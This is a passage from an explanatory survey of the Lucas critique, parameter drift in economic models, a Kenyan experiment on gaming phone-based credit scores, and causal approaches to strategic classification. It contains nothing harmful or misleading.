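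His more general argument applies to every DSGE model. When an economist estimates a wrong model, the estimates are the values that make it fit the data best. A change in policy changes the data, which usually changes those values, even if people's tastes and the available technology stay the same. If the model were right, only the policy parameters would change.

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez give an artificial example in which population growth causes the drift. Each person lives for two periods, working when young and living on savings when old. Everybody has a discount factor of 0.96, meaning that a unit of satisfaction next period counts for 0.96 of one today. An economist fits a model with a single household that lives forever. If population grows by 2 percent a period, the estimated discount factor settles at about 1.10, and if it grows by 5 percent, at about 1.04. The economist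 would wrongly conclude that people value the future more than the present and that their patience varies over time.

A change in policy can produce the same kind of false drift. In *Are DSGE Approximating Models Invariant to Shifts in Policy?* (2011), Cogley and Yagihashi simulated an economy in which firms pay a cost to change their prices, as in the example above, while the central bank's model wrongly assumes Calvo pricing. They introduced a policy change like the one under Volcker and fitted the central bank's model to data from before and after it. Some parameters shifted by economically meaningful amounts, yet policies chosen with the wrong model still gave good results. In a separate paper with the same main title, Yagihashi (2011) repeated the exercise with a model that left out the effects of credit. The parameters shifted a lot, but the extra loss of welfare was small.

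Using the wrong model did more harm in a study of taxes. In *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010) simulated an economy of households that differ in productivity and wealth, can borrow only up to a limit, and either work fixed hours or not at all. The households all have the same tastes, which never change. Chang and colleagues then fitted a model with one typical household to the economy's total output, consumption and work.

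That model fitted 200 quarters of data much better than a flexible statistical model did, so an economist could not have told from the totals that it was wrong. But when Chang and colleagues simulated the same economy under different taxes and transfers, the estimates of average productivity, the discount factor and the response of labor supply to wages all changed. The response of total employment to wages depends on how many households are close to indifferent between working and not working, and taxes and transfers change that number by changing people's wealth. Average productivity changes because the people who enter work when employment rises are less productive, on average, than those already working. The errors in the model's predictions about new policies were considerably larger than its stated margins of uncertainty.

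Schorfheide used American data from 1949 to 2003 to infer the taste for work that a simple one-household model needs to match actual hours worked. A 1 percent rise in the labor tax rate was followed by a rise of about 1 percent in this inferred taste. It seems more likely that the parameter stands in for something missing from the model than that higher taxes make people like work more.

Canova and colleagues developed two tests for drifting parameters. In both, the economist starts by fitting a model with constant parameters. The first test is whether earlier data can predict the model's forecast errors. The second is whether earlier data can predict the gaps between what people did and what the model's equations for optimal choices imply. If the model is right, neither should be predictable.

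Canova and colleagues tried both tests on simulated samples of 150 quarters, a little under 40 years. When parameters really drifted, the forecast-error test detected it in 78 to 99 percent of samples, while the optimal-choice test did so in only 5 to 28 percent. They also simulated an economy with constant parameters in which firms could vary how hard they ran their machines, and fitted a model without that choice. The forecast-error test then wrongly signaled drift in 80 percent of samples, and the optimal-choice test did so in none. When the forecast-error test alone signals drift, an economist can't be sure whether a parameter has moved or the model lacks a mechanism. Canova and colleagues recommend using both tests, which still assume that the model is otherwise correct.

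If a parameter drifts, a further comparison can show whether the drift is random or depends on the state of the economy. In simulations, this comparison identified the right kind of drift at least 97 times out of 100. Canova and colleagues applied it to a model of banks in which one parameter is the share of assets that bankers could divert for their own use. American data from 1985 to 2014 strongly favored a version in which this share rises when banks' net worth falls. As with θ, the model's builders had treated the share as a constant, but it looks more like a response to circumstances. That reading still needs a theory of why bankers behave this way, which Canova and colleagues did not provide.

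### Simple relations that did not break

Many of the simple equations that DSGE models replaced held when policy changed, though they should have broken if people's expectations matter as much as Lucas argued. Economists test whether an equation breaks in this way using a concept from *Exogeneity* (Engle, Hendry and Richard, 1983). *Exogeneity* divides the behavior of two variables, y and z, into two models. The conditional model describes how y depends on z, for example how much money people hold at a given interest rate. The marginal model describes how z itself moves, which for an interest rate includes the central bank's policy.

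The variable z is weakly exogenous if an economist can learn everything of interest about the relation from the conditional model, without modeling z. It is super-exogenous if, in addition, the parameters of the conditional model stay the same when interventions change the marginal model. Super-exogeneity is therefore a form of invariance under interventions that change how z comes about.

To test for super-exogeneity, economists look for a time when the marginal model clearly changed and check whether the conditional model changed too. In Sargent's model of investment, for example, firms respond much more strongly to today's tax once tax changes become more persistent. If the marginal model changes in this way and the coefficient on z stays the same, expectations of this kind cannot be driving y. In a second version, economists find variables that account for the breaks in the marginal model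 and add them to the conditional model. If z is super-exogenous, these variables should add no explanatory power.

Neil Ericsson and John Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, searched the literature citing Lucas's paper for evidence that the problem occurs in real data. They found virtually none, and most of the works did not test the critique. They also collected studies in which super-exogeneity had held up, many of them on the demand for money. In their view, Lucas had shown that policy changes can break a relation, but whether they do has to be tested for each relation.

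Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2003), in *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models*, compared forward-looking models, which economists had built to survive changes in policy, with simple models based only on past data. Some of the forward-looking models were less stable across policy changes than the simple ones, probably because they fitted worse to begin with, and a theory of expectations keeps a model stable only if the theory is roughly right.

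The main objection to the super-exogeneity results is that the tests have low power, so they often miss real breaks. Jesper Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which people respond to changes in monetary policy and the response matters. In samples of realistic length, the super-exogeneity test generally failed to detect this response. Other tests have the same weakness. Atsushi Inoue and Barbara Rossi devised a test that separates stable from unstable parameters in a DSGE model, but Hurtado notes that in their own simulations it needs unrealistically long samples to work well. A relation that passes such a test may be invariant, or it may have changed too little for a few decades of data to reveal.

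Even with low power, the tests would probably have detected a very large break, so their results are still informative. Glenn Rudebusch (2005), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, explains how expectations can matter while simple relations look stable. He worked out the effects of changes in the Federal Reserve's rule of about the size that economists had estimated, using models in which forward-looking households and firms respond to policy as Lucas said they would. But the changes in the rule were modest, and the simple relations that an economist would fit to the resulting data moved too little for the usual tests to detect reliably.

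The record suggests that people adapt to modest policy changes, but often so little that a simple relation remains usable for some time. The forecasts of the 1970s are a reason not to assume the same of larger or more lasting changes. The record also comes from firms and households that set prices, worked and saved for their own reasons, and had nothing to gain from making an economist's equation fail.

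## A field experiment in Kenya with scoring rules that people tried to game

Loan applicants, by contrast, gain when a lender's equation fails in their favor. In Kenya, many lenders offer small loans through smartphone apps and set the amount using a score that a machine learning model calculates from the customer's phone use. Around 2018, about 27 percent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's approval patterns over several months, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

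These scores rely largely on spurious features, which are inputs that correlate with the outcome but do not cause it. People who repay loans may make more phone calls, but making more calls does not help anybody repay. A customer who makes extra calls to raise their score without changing the outcome is gaming it. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested whether a scoring rule does better if its designer first measures how hard each habit is to fake. They described their approach as a machine learning version of Lucas's argument, because a rule that uses a habit also gives people a reason to change it.

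### Paying people to change their phone habits

Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, which runs a research lab in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 indicators of how they used their phones, such as the number and timing of calls and texts, battery levels and which apps they opened. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app offered cash instead. Participants could accept a new "challenge" each Wednesday and received their earnings by mobile money a week later. The maximum payment was 250 Kenyan shillings at first and later 1,000, or about $10. Average payments were similar to a typical digital loan, which was about $5.

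The first stage lasted 19 weeks in 2019. In control weeks, participants got a fixed payment however they used their phones, which showed their natural behavior. In other weeks, the app paid them for one randomly chosen phone activity at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. Some rates were negative, so participants lost money for each action. Because the rates were random, Björkegren and colleagues could attribute differences in behavior to the money.

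People responded to the payments, but much more for some habits than for others. Paying one extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25 a week, while paying one extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by about 0.5. The estimate for texts is imprecise, with a standard error of 16, but a joint test across habits gave strong evidence that people changed the habits they were paid to change.

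### What it costs to fake a habit

To predict behavior under rules that nobody had tried yet, Björkegren and colleagues needed a response model, which describes how agents change their behavior when a rule is put in force. Suppose a rule pays α + βx′ to a person who makes x′ calls a week, and that the person would naturally make x. Suppose also that moving away from the natural level costs (c/2)(x′ − x)². The first extra calls are then nearly free, and each further call costs more than the last. The person chooses x′ to maximize

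α + βx′ − (c/2)(x′ − x)²

One more call brings in β and costs c(x′ − x). The person stops where the two are equal, so the chosen level, x*, is

x* = x + β/c

If the rule uses several habits, β becomes a list of weights and c becomes a matrix C. Its diagonal holds the cost of faking each habit, and its other entries show whether faking one habit makes another easier or harder to fake. The same reasoning gives

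x* = x + C⁻¹β

Given C, this formula predicts the response to any set of weights. C therefore has the same role as the deep parameters in Sargent's model of investment.

Björkegren and colleagues estimated the cost of faking 64 habits. They set the off-diagonal entries of the cost matrix to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate them precisely. The table gives some of the estimates and the cost the formula implies for doing something ten extra times in a week.

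| Habit | Estimated c (cents per action²) | Implied cost of 10 extra a week |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 2 cents |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 2 cents |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 24 cents |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 56 cents |
| Calls with people not in contacts | 1.93 | 97 cents |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | $3.02 |

Texts were easy to fake, calls were harder, and getting many different people to send a text was harder still. Complicated measures, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day, were harder to fake than simple counts. People also differed in how easily they could game the rules. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change a habit as someone at the 10th. Participants who reported advanced technical skills found it only 9 percent easier on average, so most of the variation came from things the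 designer could not see.

The quadratic cost is an assumption, and it implies that doubling the reward doubles the change in behavior. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) checked this against the random rates and found it roughly right, although people seemed to respond less to deductions than to rewards.

### A rule that allows for gaming

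An ordinary regression chooses α and β to minimize the average of

(y − α − βx)²

where y is the payment the designer would like to make, for instance a larger one to people with higher incomes. This treats x as fixed. Björkegren and colleagues call their alternative strategy-robust. It minimizes the average of

(y − α − β(x + C⁻¹β))²

so that β counts both as the weight on a habit and as the incentive to fake it.

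If everyone finds gaming equally easy, it wastes effort but does not reduce accuracy, because everyone's behavior shifts by the same amount and the designer can subtract that amount through the intercept α. Accuracy falls when some people find gaming easier than others, because the designer cannot tell people who naturally make many calls from people who are good at faking them.

Suppose a single habit measures the outcome perfectly, so that y = x, and both have variance 1. Let g = 1/c be a person's ease of faking, with mean 1 and variance 0.5, unrelated to x. The habit becomes x + gβ, and the score becomes α + βx + β²g. If the designer sets the intercept to cancel the average shift, the mean squared error is

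(1 − β)² + β⁴ × (variance of g)

The first term is the error from giving true information too little weight, and the second is the noise from gaming. The naive rule uses a weight of 1, which produces no error when nobody games but an error of 0.50 after gaming. The total error is lowest, at about 0.21, when the weight is about 0.68 and the two terms are 0.10 and 0.11. Lowering the weight reduces the noise in two ways, because people fake less and what they fake counts for less.

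This result assumes that how easily people can fake a habit is unrelated to the outcome. If the people who deserve high scores also find the habit easier to change, they will change it more, which helps distinguish them from everyone else. Gaming can then make a rule more accurate, and the designer may do better to raise the habit's weight.

### When people could see the rules

In the second stage, from November 2019 to January 2020, the app paid people according to how it classified them. One challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone classified as a high earner. Others rewarded people for being classified as intelligent, married or good with technology. Random assignment determined whether a participant faced a naive or a robust rule, and whether the rule was secret or disclosed. The naive rules came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and both kinds of rule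 used at most three habits.

Participants who saw the rule got it in plain language, along with a calculator with sliders. For example, a robust rule for income paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. The naive rule for income deducted almost four times as much for each text sent. By the formula above, that weight gave a typical person reason to send about 11 fewer texts a week, compared with about 3 fewer for the robust rule's weight on texts sent. The two rules put similar weights on calls, which are harder to fake.

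Disclosure mattered because people were bad at guessing what secret rules rewarded. Only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behavior went in the rewarded direction when the rules were secret, compared with 75.4 percent when they were disclosed.

The next table shows the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what a rule paid and what the designers wanted to pay.

| | Income: naive | Income: robust | All targets: naive | All targets: robust |
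|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reason to game | $3.57 | $3.58 | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Predicted if disclosed | $3.70 | $3.59 | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual, secret | $3.55 | $3.53 | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual, disclosed | $3.68 | $3.48 | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Once people could see the rules, the robust ones had 11 percent lower error than the naive ones across all targets (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). The robust rules were slightly less accurate than the naive ones in the control weeks, as in the one-habit example, but their advantage when people started gaming was larger than that loss.

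Disclosing the naive rules raised their error by 23 percent, while replacing a secret naive rule with a disclosed robust one raised it by only 9.3 percent. An earlier version of the study, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), reported increases of 17 percent for standard rules and 6 percent for robust ones. The 6 percent is not quite comparable with the 9.3 percent, because it seems to compare disclosed robust rules with their own secret versions. The same comparison in the 2025 results gives about 11 percent. For what appears to be the full switch from secret naive rules to disclosed robust ones, the 2023 version reported an increase of under 8 percent. The robust rules' advantage appears in both versions, but its size is less certain, and the 2025 estimates have standard errors of 4 to 6 percentage points. The first public version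 had a less cautious title, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020).

The experiment probably overstates how much a typical scoring rule would gain from being made robust to gaming. Björkegren and colleagues favored targets for which the naive and robust rules differed enough to compare, and they acknowledge in the appendix that such rules may be unusually sensitive to gaming. One target was the number of texts a person had sent in the first control week, which is one of the easiest things in the study to fake. Phone habits also explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income and in intelligence. Even without gaming, the income rule was barely more accurate than paying everybody the same amount.

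The response model was better at ranking rules than at predicting the size of their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed naive rules, far above the actual $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that invite gaming, so the costs may not need to be measured precisely. In a survey that partly supports this, they asked 171 people, mostly online workers with no special knowledge of Kenya, to guess how strongly phone users would respond to payments. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule based on the guesses still captured about four-fifths of the improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

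When Björkegren and colleagues removed the unexplained differences in people's gaming ability from their model, it ranked the disclosed rules no better than a model that assumed no gaming. They had set the size of these differences partly by judgment, first choosing a setting that made the robust rules noticeably different from the naive ones. After comparing the model with people's behavior, they kept that setting in all but one week.

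Designers could instead drop the habits that are easiest to fake, but this did slightly worse in simulations because those habits still carry information. They could also score only features that cause the outcome, but that would rule out most phone habits. Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain them on new data, but retraining may never settle on a stable rule.

### What had to stay fixed

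The robust rules could work when people's behavior changed, but only if C stayed roughly the same. Björkegren and colleagues measured C during 2019 and used it over the following weeks on largely the same people, who had the same phones, paid similar prices for calls and texts, and could win similar amounts. Among participants who had never been paid for the specific habits in a rule, the error under disclosure was $4.11 for the robust rules and $4.68 for the naive ones, so the results don't come only from testing people whose responses had gone into the estimates. The response model was therefore good enough for one class of interventions, changes in the rule's weights, but the experiment did not test what happens when faking becomes easier.

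In the one-habit example, suppose a few people get much better tools, so that the variance of g rises from 0.5 to 5 while the mean stays at 1. The robust weight of 0.68 now gives an error of 0.10 + 1.08, or about 1.18. Ignoring the habit and giving everybody the average score would give an error of 1. The rule that allowed for gaming is now worse than no rule, even though its formula, its weight and the average ease of faking are unchanged. The method still works, but only if somebody notices the change and measures g again, which would lower the weight to about 0.39 and the error to about 0.49.

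Better tools for gaming the rules might include a script that sends texts or a drawer full of SIM cards. Larger rewards could have a similar effect without new technology, because many people who would never buy a $50 tool to win $10 might buy one to get a $500 loan. A smooth quadratic cost function estimated from small payments would not predict that jump in manipulation.

Björkegren and colleagues suggest that a designer could model the costs, for instance by linking C to the price of a phone call. The designer could then adjust the rule when the price changed, without running a new experiment. This extension is sensible, but it assumes that the link between prices and costs stays fixed, and it covers only the sources of change that the designer thought to include.

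### How AI tools changed the cost of a good application

The clearest evidence of AI changing how hard it is to game a measure comes from job applications. Employers have long used a letter written for a specific job as a sign of a good candidate. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why such a sign can work even if it has no value in itself. If the workers who can fake it most easily are also the most able, they will produce more of it, and employers can learn from it.

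Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short online jobs, from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to rate how closely each application fitted the job description. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, an application that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs worth $30 to $250. Better-fitted applications also took more effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job.

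After AI writing tools spread, employers paid much less attention to how well an application fitted the job, and fit no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the work. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, those that fitted the job better had taken less effort. The average time between opening a job description and applying fell from 1.47 to 1.08 minutes, while the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

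In April 2023, the site gave subscribers on certain plans access to that tool, which writes an application with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) could therefore compare workers who had access with workers who did not in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. They measured fit by the overlap in keywords between the application and the job description. Using the tool raised fit by 1.31 standard deviations, with the largest gains for workers whose earlier applications had been the most generic. Across the market, the correlation between fit and employer replies fell by 52 percent. The fall began in the first month and also affected applications written without the tool, since employers could not tell which were which. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool, so some of the change may have come from outside the site.

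Unlike in the one-habit example, where a few people pulled ahead of the rest, the AI tools here brought weaker applicants closer to stronger ones. This removed the difference in effort that had made the applications informative. Experiments have found similar effects. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026), people wrote pitches to employers or investors with and without AI. Access to AI made the pitches better but more alike, and evaluators' errors in judging expertise rose by the equivalent of 4 to 9 percent. *Labor market signals* (2026) likewise reports that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews.

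The extent of the damage to hiring is less clear. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications carry no information about ability. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often than before, and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. The model was fitted to data from before ChatGPT, so these figures describe a complete loss of the signal rather than what happened on the site. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the months after the tool's launch. Employers may have limited the damage by turning to other evidence. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score on the site rose by 22 percent. Past work is harder to fake than a letter, but when employers rely on it, newcomers have more trouble getting a first job.

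None of these studies covers credit scores based on phone use, where the effort needed to game the score could change in a similar way. The Kenyan estimates date from 2019, when sending a hundred texts or opening an app every day took a person's time. An AI agent that operates the phone could do both with almost no effort from the owner, though it would still struggle to get many different people to call.

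## Scoring people only on what causes the outcome

A lender could avoid most of these tricks by ignoring phone habits and scoring applicants on things that help them repay, such as income. Someone who earns more to get a loan also becomes more likely to repay it. If every input to a score helps cause the outcome, and people can change an input only by changing the thing it measures, then effort to raise the score also improves the outcome, and more optimization pressure would do good instead of harm. In one model of lending, this reasoning leads to a proof that a rule's errors vanish once applicants are willing to try hard enough.

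The field behind this proof is strategic classification, in which an institution announces a rule and people spend effort or money to change their features and get a better decision. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys the field. One branch treats every change as gaming and tries to limit the damage. Another distinguishes features that cause the outcome from proxies, because a university should want students to study more, even if they do it to pass an admission threshold.

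### Good incentives require causal knowledge

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) gives the example of a software company that favors job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If writing open-source code makes people better engineers, the policy improves the applicants. But if skilled engineers simply contribute more, applicants who add contributions to get the job will be no more skilled than before. Both explanations fit records in which contributions and skill go together.

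Miller and colleagues define the improvement from a rule as the average outcome after people respond to it, minus the average before. They prove that anyone who can reliably design rules with positive improvement can also work out which way causation runs. A procedure for designing such rules would take data and a measure of how hard each feature is to change, then either return a rule that produces improvement or report that none exists. If skill is the outcome and applicants can change only their contributions, the procedure returns a rule exactly when contributions affect skill. Someone who knew which variables were directly linked, but not the direction of any link, could find every direction by running the procedure once per link.

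The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause would raise the average of the effect. Observational data cannot always show which variable causes which, so a procedure that always found good incentives would need causal knowledge from another source. An experiment can supply that knowledge, but a designer who has only past correlations has to guess.

A rule can also produce improvement without scoring a cause. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, point out that universities choose doctoral students partly by recommendation letters, which reflect research ability but do not create it. The easiest way to get a strong letter may still be to do good research. They describe a chain in which X₁ causes the outcome Y, and Y causes the proxy X₂:

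Y = X₁ + U₁

X₂ = αY + U₂

The U terms are random. Suppose α is 3 and the university scores only X₂. A person can raise X₁ by a₁, or raise X₂ directly by a₂, as long as a₁² + a₂² is at most 1. The score goes up by 3a₁ + a₂, which is largest when a₁ is about 0.95 and a₂ is about 0.32. The outcome then rises by about 0.95, nearly as much as it would if the university scored X₁ itself, when it would rise by 1.

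This works only while X₂ is hard to fake. If faking takes a hundredth of the effort, so that the limit becomes a₁² + 0.01a₂² ≤ 1, people do best by putting most of their effort into faking, and the outcome rises by only 0.29. Scoring people only on X₁ still raises it by 1.

### A rule whose errors disappear when people try harder

Góis, Hegde and colleagues proved the most favorable result for causal scoring in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026). In their running example, a bank decides whom to lend to. Income affects whether an applicant repays. Education does not, but it predicts repayment because both depend on the applicant's socioeconomic background. The bank doesn't observe this shared cause, which is called a hidden confounder.

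Approval is worth δ to every applicant, so no one will spend more than δ to get it. Applicants know the rule, and those it would reject make the cheapest change that gets them approved, provided it costs no more than δ. The bank wants to make as few mistakes as possible after applicants have responded, and it also counts rejecting someone who would have repaid as a mistake.

Because background is hidden, income alone does not always settle whether somebody will repay. At some incomes, people from one background repay and people from another default. Góis and colleagues call these incomes the ambiguous region. Their theorem (Theorem 4.6) rests on the following assumptions:

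- Causal features and the hidden factor together determine repayment completely, with nothing left to chance.
- Repayment depends on a score that changes continuously with the causal features. Each causal feature has a direction of change that never lowers the score, and this direction is the same for every background.
- From any point in the ambiguous region, a change of limited size takes an applicant to a point where people of every background repay.
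- The cost of a change is the distance between the old and new features, measured for instance in a straight line.

The setup also implies that changes to causal features are real, so an applicant whose income rises in the model actually earns more.

Under these assumptions, there is a rule using only causal features that makes no mistakes when δ is at or above a finite threshold. The rule approves applicants only at or beyond the upper edge of the ambiguous region, where everyone repays. The threshold is the greatest distance anyone in the region must move to reach that edge.

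The proof covers three groups. Applicants who already qualify stay where they are and repay. Those in the ambiguous region can all reach the edge, so they move there and repay too. Applicants below the region either move to the edge and repay or stay put. Those who stay put would have defaulted, so the bank is right to reject them.

Góis and colleagues illustrate this with an income measure spread evenly between −1 and 1. Half the applicants have a good background and repay if their income is at least −0.5. The others repay only if their income is at least 0. The ambiguous region runs from −0.5 to 0, so the causal rule approves applicants with an income of at least 0, and the threshold for δ is 0.5. The percentages below are calculated from this example.

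| Value of approval (δ) | Approved | Approved but default | Rejected but would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

More effort reduces error here because applicants can only get approved by earning more, and the bank has set its income threshold at a level that guarantees repayment. Nobody gains by exceeding the threshold, so a larger δ just brings more people up to it. The bank also doesn't need to know δ exactly. If δ is lower than the bank expected, the rule rejects some good borrowers but still approves no bad ones.

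The best rule for the old data does much worse. It requires less income from applicants whose spurious feature suggests a good background. When δ is 0.5, it approves about 87 percent of applicants, and about 16 percent of all applicants get a loan and default.

Using the spurious feature helps when people can't change much. In this example, the best linear rule still includes it when δ is just below 1/3, then switches abruptly to income alone. The theorem guarantees zero error only when δ is at least 1/2, so its threshold is a conservative guide to when the bank should ignore spurious features.

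The causal rule makes one applicant in eight earn more to get a loan they would have repaid at their original income. The error rate does not count this burden, so Góis and colleagues also asked whether applicants are better off. When δ is 0.5, applicants do better on average under the causal rule if defaulting costs them more than about 0.43. They can prefer this stricter rule even if a loan they default on is worth slightly more to them than no loan.

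Góis and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data with one causal feature, one spurious feature and a hidden factor with two values. They searched a grid of linear rules for the one with the fewest errors after applicants adapted. As δ rose, the best rule's weight on the spurious feature shrank to zero. They also chose rules for one value of δ and tested them at another. When applicants tried harder than expected, the rules that used both features lost accuracy but the causal rules did not.

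A second set of experiments used real incomes and ages from a public credit dataset, with age as the spurious feature, and gave the same pattern. But Góis and colleagues generated the hidden factor and the repayments themselves, because no dataset shows how each person would have repaid after changing their income. The experiments therefore confirm that the mathematics works with realistic incomes, but they are not evidence that real borrowers who raise their incomes to meet a bank's rule go on to repay.

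### When repayment also depends on luck

Real borrowers fall ill or lose their jobs at every income, so there may be no income at which everybody repays. Góis and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case (Theorem 5.2), in which the bank forecasts each applicant's probability of repaying. They measure a forecast's error as −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. The error is 0 bits for a forecast that was certain and right, and 1 bit for a forecast of 50 percent. It has no upper limit, because a wrong forecast can be arbitrarily close to certain.

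After people adapt, the average error has three parts: pure chance, error from not knowing the hidden factor, and transfer error, which comes from applying a relation learned from the old population to the new one. For a causal rule fitted to the old data, transfer error is zero, and the total error is at most the uncertainty about the hidden factor plus the remaining uncertainty about repayment given the features.

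A rule that also uses spurious features has no such limit. Suppose the bank lends only when it forecasts at least a 99 percent chance of repayment, and applicants reach that level by changing a spurious feature. Each applicant who defaults adds an error of about 6.6 bits, and a stricter threshold would make the error per default larger.

This guarantee rules out very large errors but ensures little accuracy. A bank that predicted a 50 percent chance of repayment for everybody would also have a bounded error, of exactly 1 bit, and nobody could game its forecasts. In simulations, the causal rule did far better than the rule with both features when the spurious feature was easy to change, and slightly worse when the causal feature was the easy one to change. A bank that doesn't know which features are easy to change might still accept the small loss to protect itself against the larger one.

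Zero transfer error also depends on the hidden factor being unrelated to the causal features. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) makes this assumption explicit. It shows that adaptation to a model using only causal features changes how many people have each income but not how repayment depends on income, whereas adaptation to a model using spurious features changes both.

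The assumption is doubtful in the lending example, since people from well-off families tend to earn more. High earners in the old data then repay partly because of their background, and people who raise their incomes to get a loan don't change their background. The bank will overestimate how likely they are to repay, even though income does affect repayment. The same thing happened in Weichwald and Peters's three-variable system, where the proxy was a true cause of the goal but the fitted slope was 3.5 times the causal effect. This problem doesn't affect the zero-error theorem, because its rule approves only people who would repay whatever their background.

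### Changing the record instead of the cause

A small example with exact numbers shows how much causal scoring protects against, and where the protection stops. Let

Y = Xc + ε

Xs = Y + η

where Y is the outcome, Xc is its cause, Xs is a spurious feature that reflects the outcome, and the random terms ε and η each have variance 1. Miller and colleagues use the same structure in one of their examples. The best prediction from both features is their average, Xc/2 + Xs/2. It misses Y by (ε − η)/2, so its mean squared error is 0.5. The best prediction from the cause alone is Xc, which misses by ε and has an error of 1.

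If people shift Xs by a without changing anything else, the prediction from both features moves by a/2 but Y does not change. The prediction's error becomes 0.5 + 0.25a², which passes 1 when a is about 1.4 and reaches 25.5 when a is 10. The causal rule's error stays at 1 for any a.

The causal rule does worse when people falsify the record of Xc. If they shift the recorded value by b without changing Xc itself, as an applicant does with a forged payslip, the causal rule's prediction moves by the full b and its error becomes 1 + b². The rule that averages both features gives the record half the weight, so its error is 0.5 + 0.25b².

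| What people change | Error using both features | Error using the cause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Xs, by 10 | 25.5 | 1 |
| Xc itself, by 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The record of Xc, by 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| The record of Xc, by 10 | 25.5 | 101 |

These figures assume that the designer does not know the shift and so cannot subtract it. The two rules would compare similarly if people shifted by different amounts, because a rule that relies on a single feature has no other features to reduce the effect of tampering with it.

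A bank sees income only through payslips and bank statements, which income causes but which don't themselves help anyone repay. In the example's terms, these records are another spurious feature, one that tracks the cause closely as long as nobody interferes. The theorem of Góis and colleagues therefore covers any change to spurious features and real changes of any size to causal ones, but not changes to how the bank measures the causal ones. Checking documents with employers would make forgery harder, but the rule's accuracy would then depend again on how hard the records are to manipulate.

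### Finding the causes by looking for what stays the same

Even a bank with perfect records has to know which features are causes. Haavelmo's idea of autonomy suggests a way to find them. If a set of features contains all the direct causes of an outcome, the relation between those features and the outcome should stay the same when other things change. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this into a statistical method for data from several environments, such as different regions, periods or experiments.

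The method takes every possible set of features and tests whether a single regression on that set fits all the environments equally well. It discards the sets that fail and keeps only the features that appear in every remaining set. In the example above, suppose a bank has data from two regions that differ only in the average of Xc. Using no features fails because the average of Y differs between the regions. Using Xs alone also fails because the average prediction error differs between them. Xc alone passes, and so does Xc together with Xs. Xc is the only feature in both passing sets, so the method correctly identifies it as a cause.

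If each test wrongly rejects the true set of causes at most 5 percent of the time, then with at least 95 percent probability every feature the method selects is a cause. This is because the method selects only features that appear in every set that passes its test, so when the true set passes, every selected feature belongs to it.

The method's caution also means it may find few causes. With data from only one environment, it identifies none, and even with several it may miss some. The environments can differ in almost any way, for reasons the researcher need not know, as long as the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same in all of them. A recession that makes people at every income more likely to default would break this condition. The number of feature sets to test also doubles with each added feature. Twenty features give more than a million sets, and the app in Kenya recorded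 over 1,000 indicators.

Images and text raise a further problem because the inputs are pixels or words, and nobody has listed the candidate causes. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for such data. IRM trains a model to turn inputs into features, and requires that a single classifier using those features be the best one in every training environment. In practice, researchers replace this requirement with a penalty that grows when a small adjustment to the classifier would reduce its error in some environment.

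IRM gives the right answer in the two-feature example if the variance of η differs between environments. The best weight on Xs is 0.5 when the variance is 1 and 0.2 when it is 4, so no single rule that uses Xs is best in both environments. Among rules that use only Xc, a weight of 1 is best in both.

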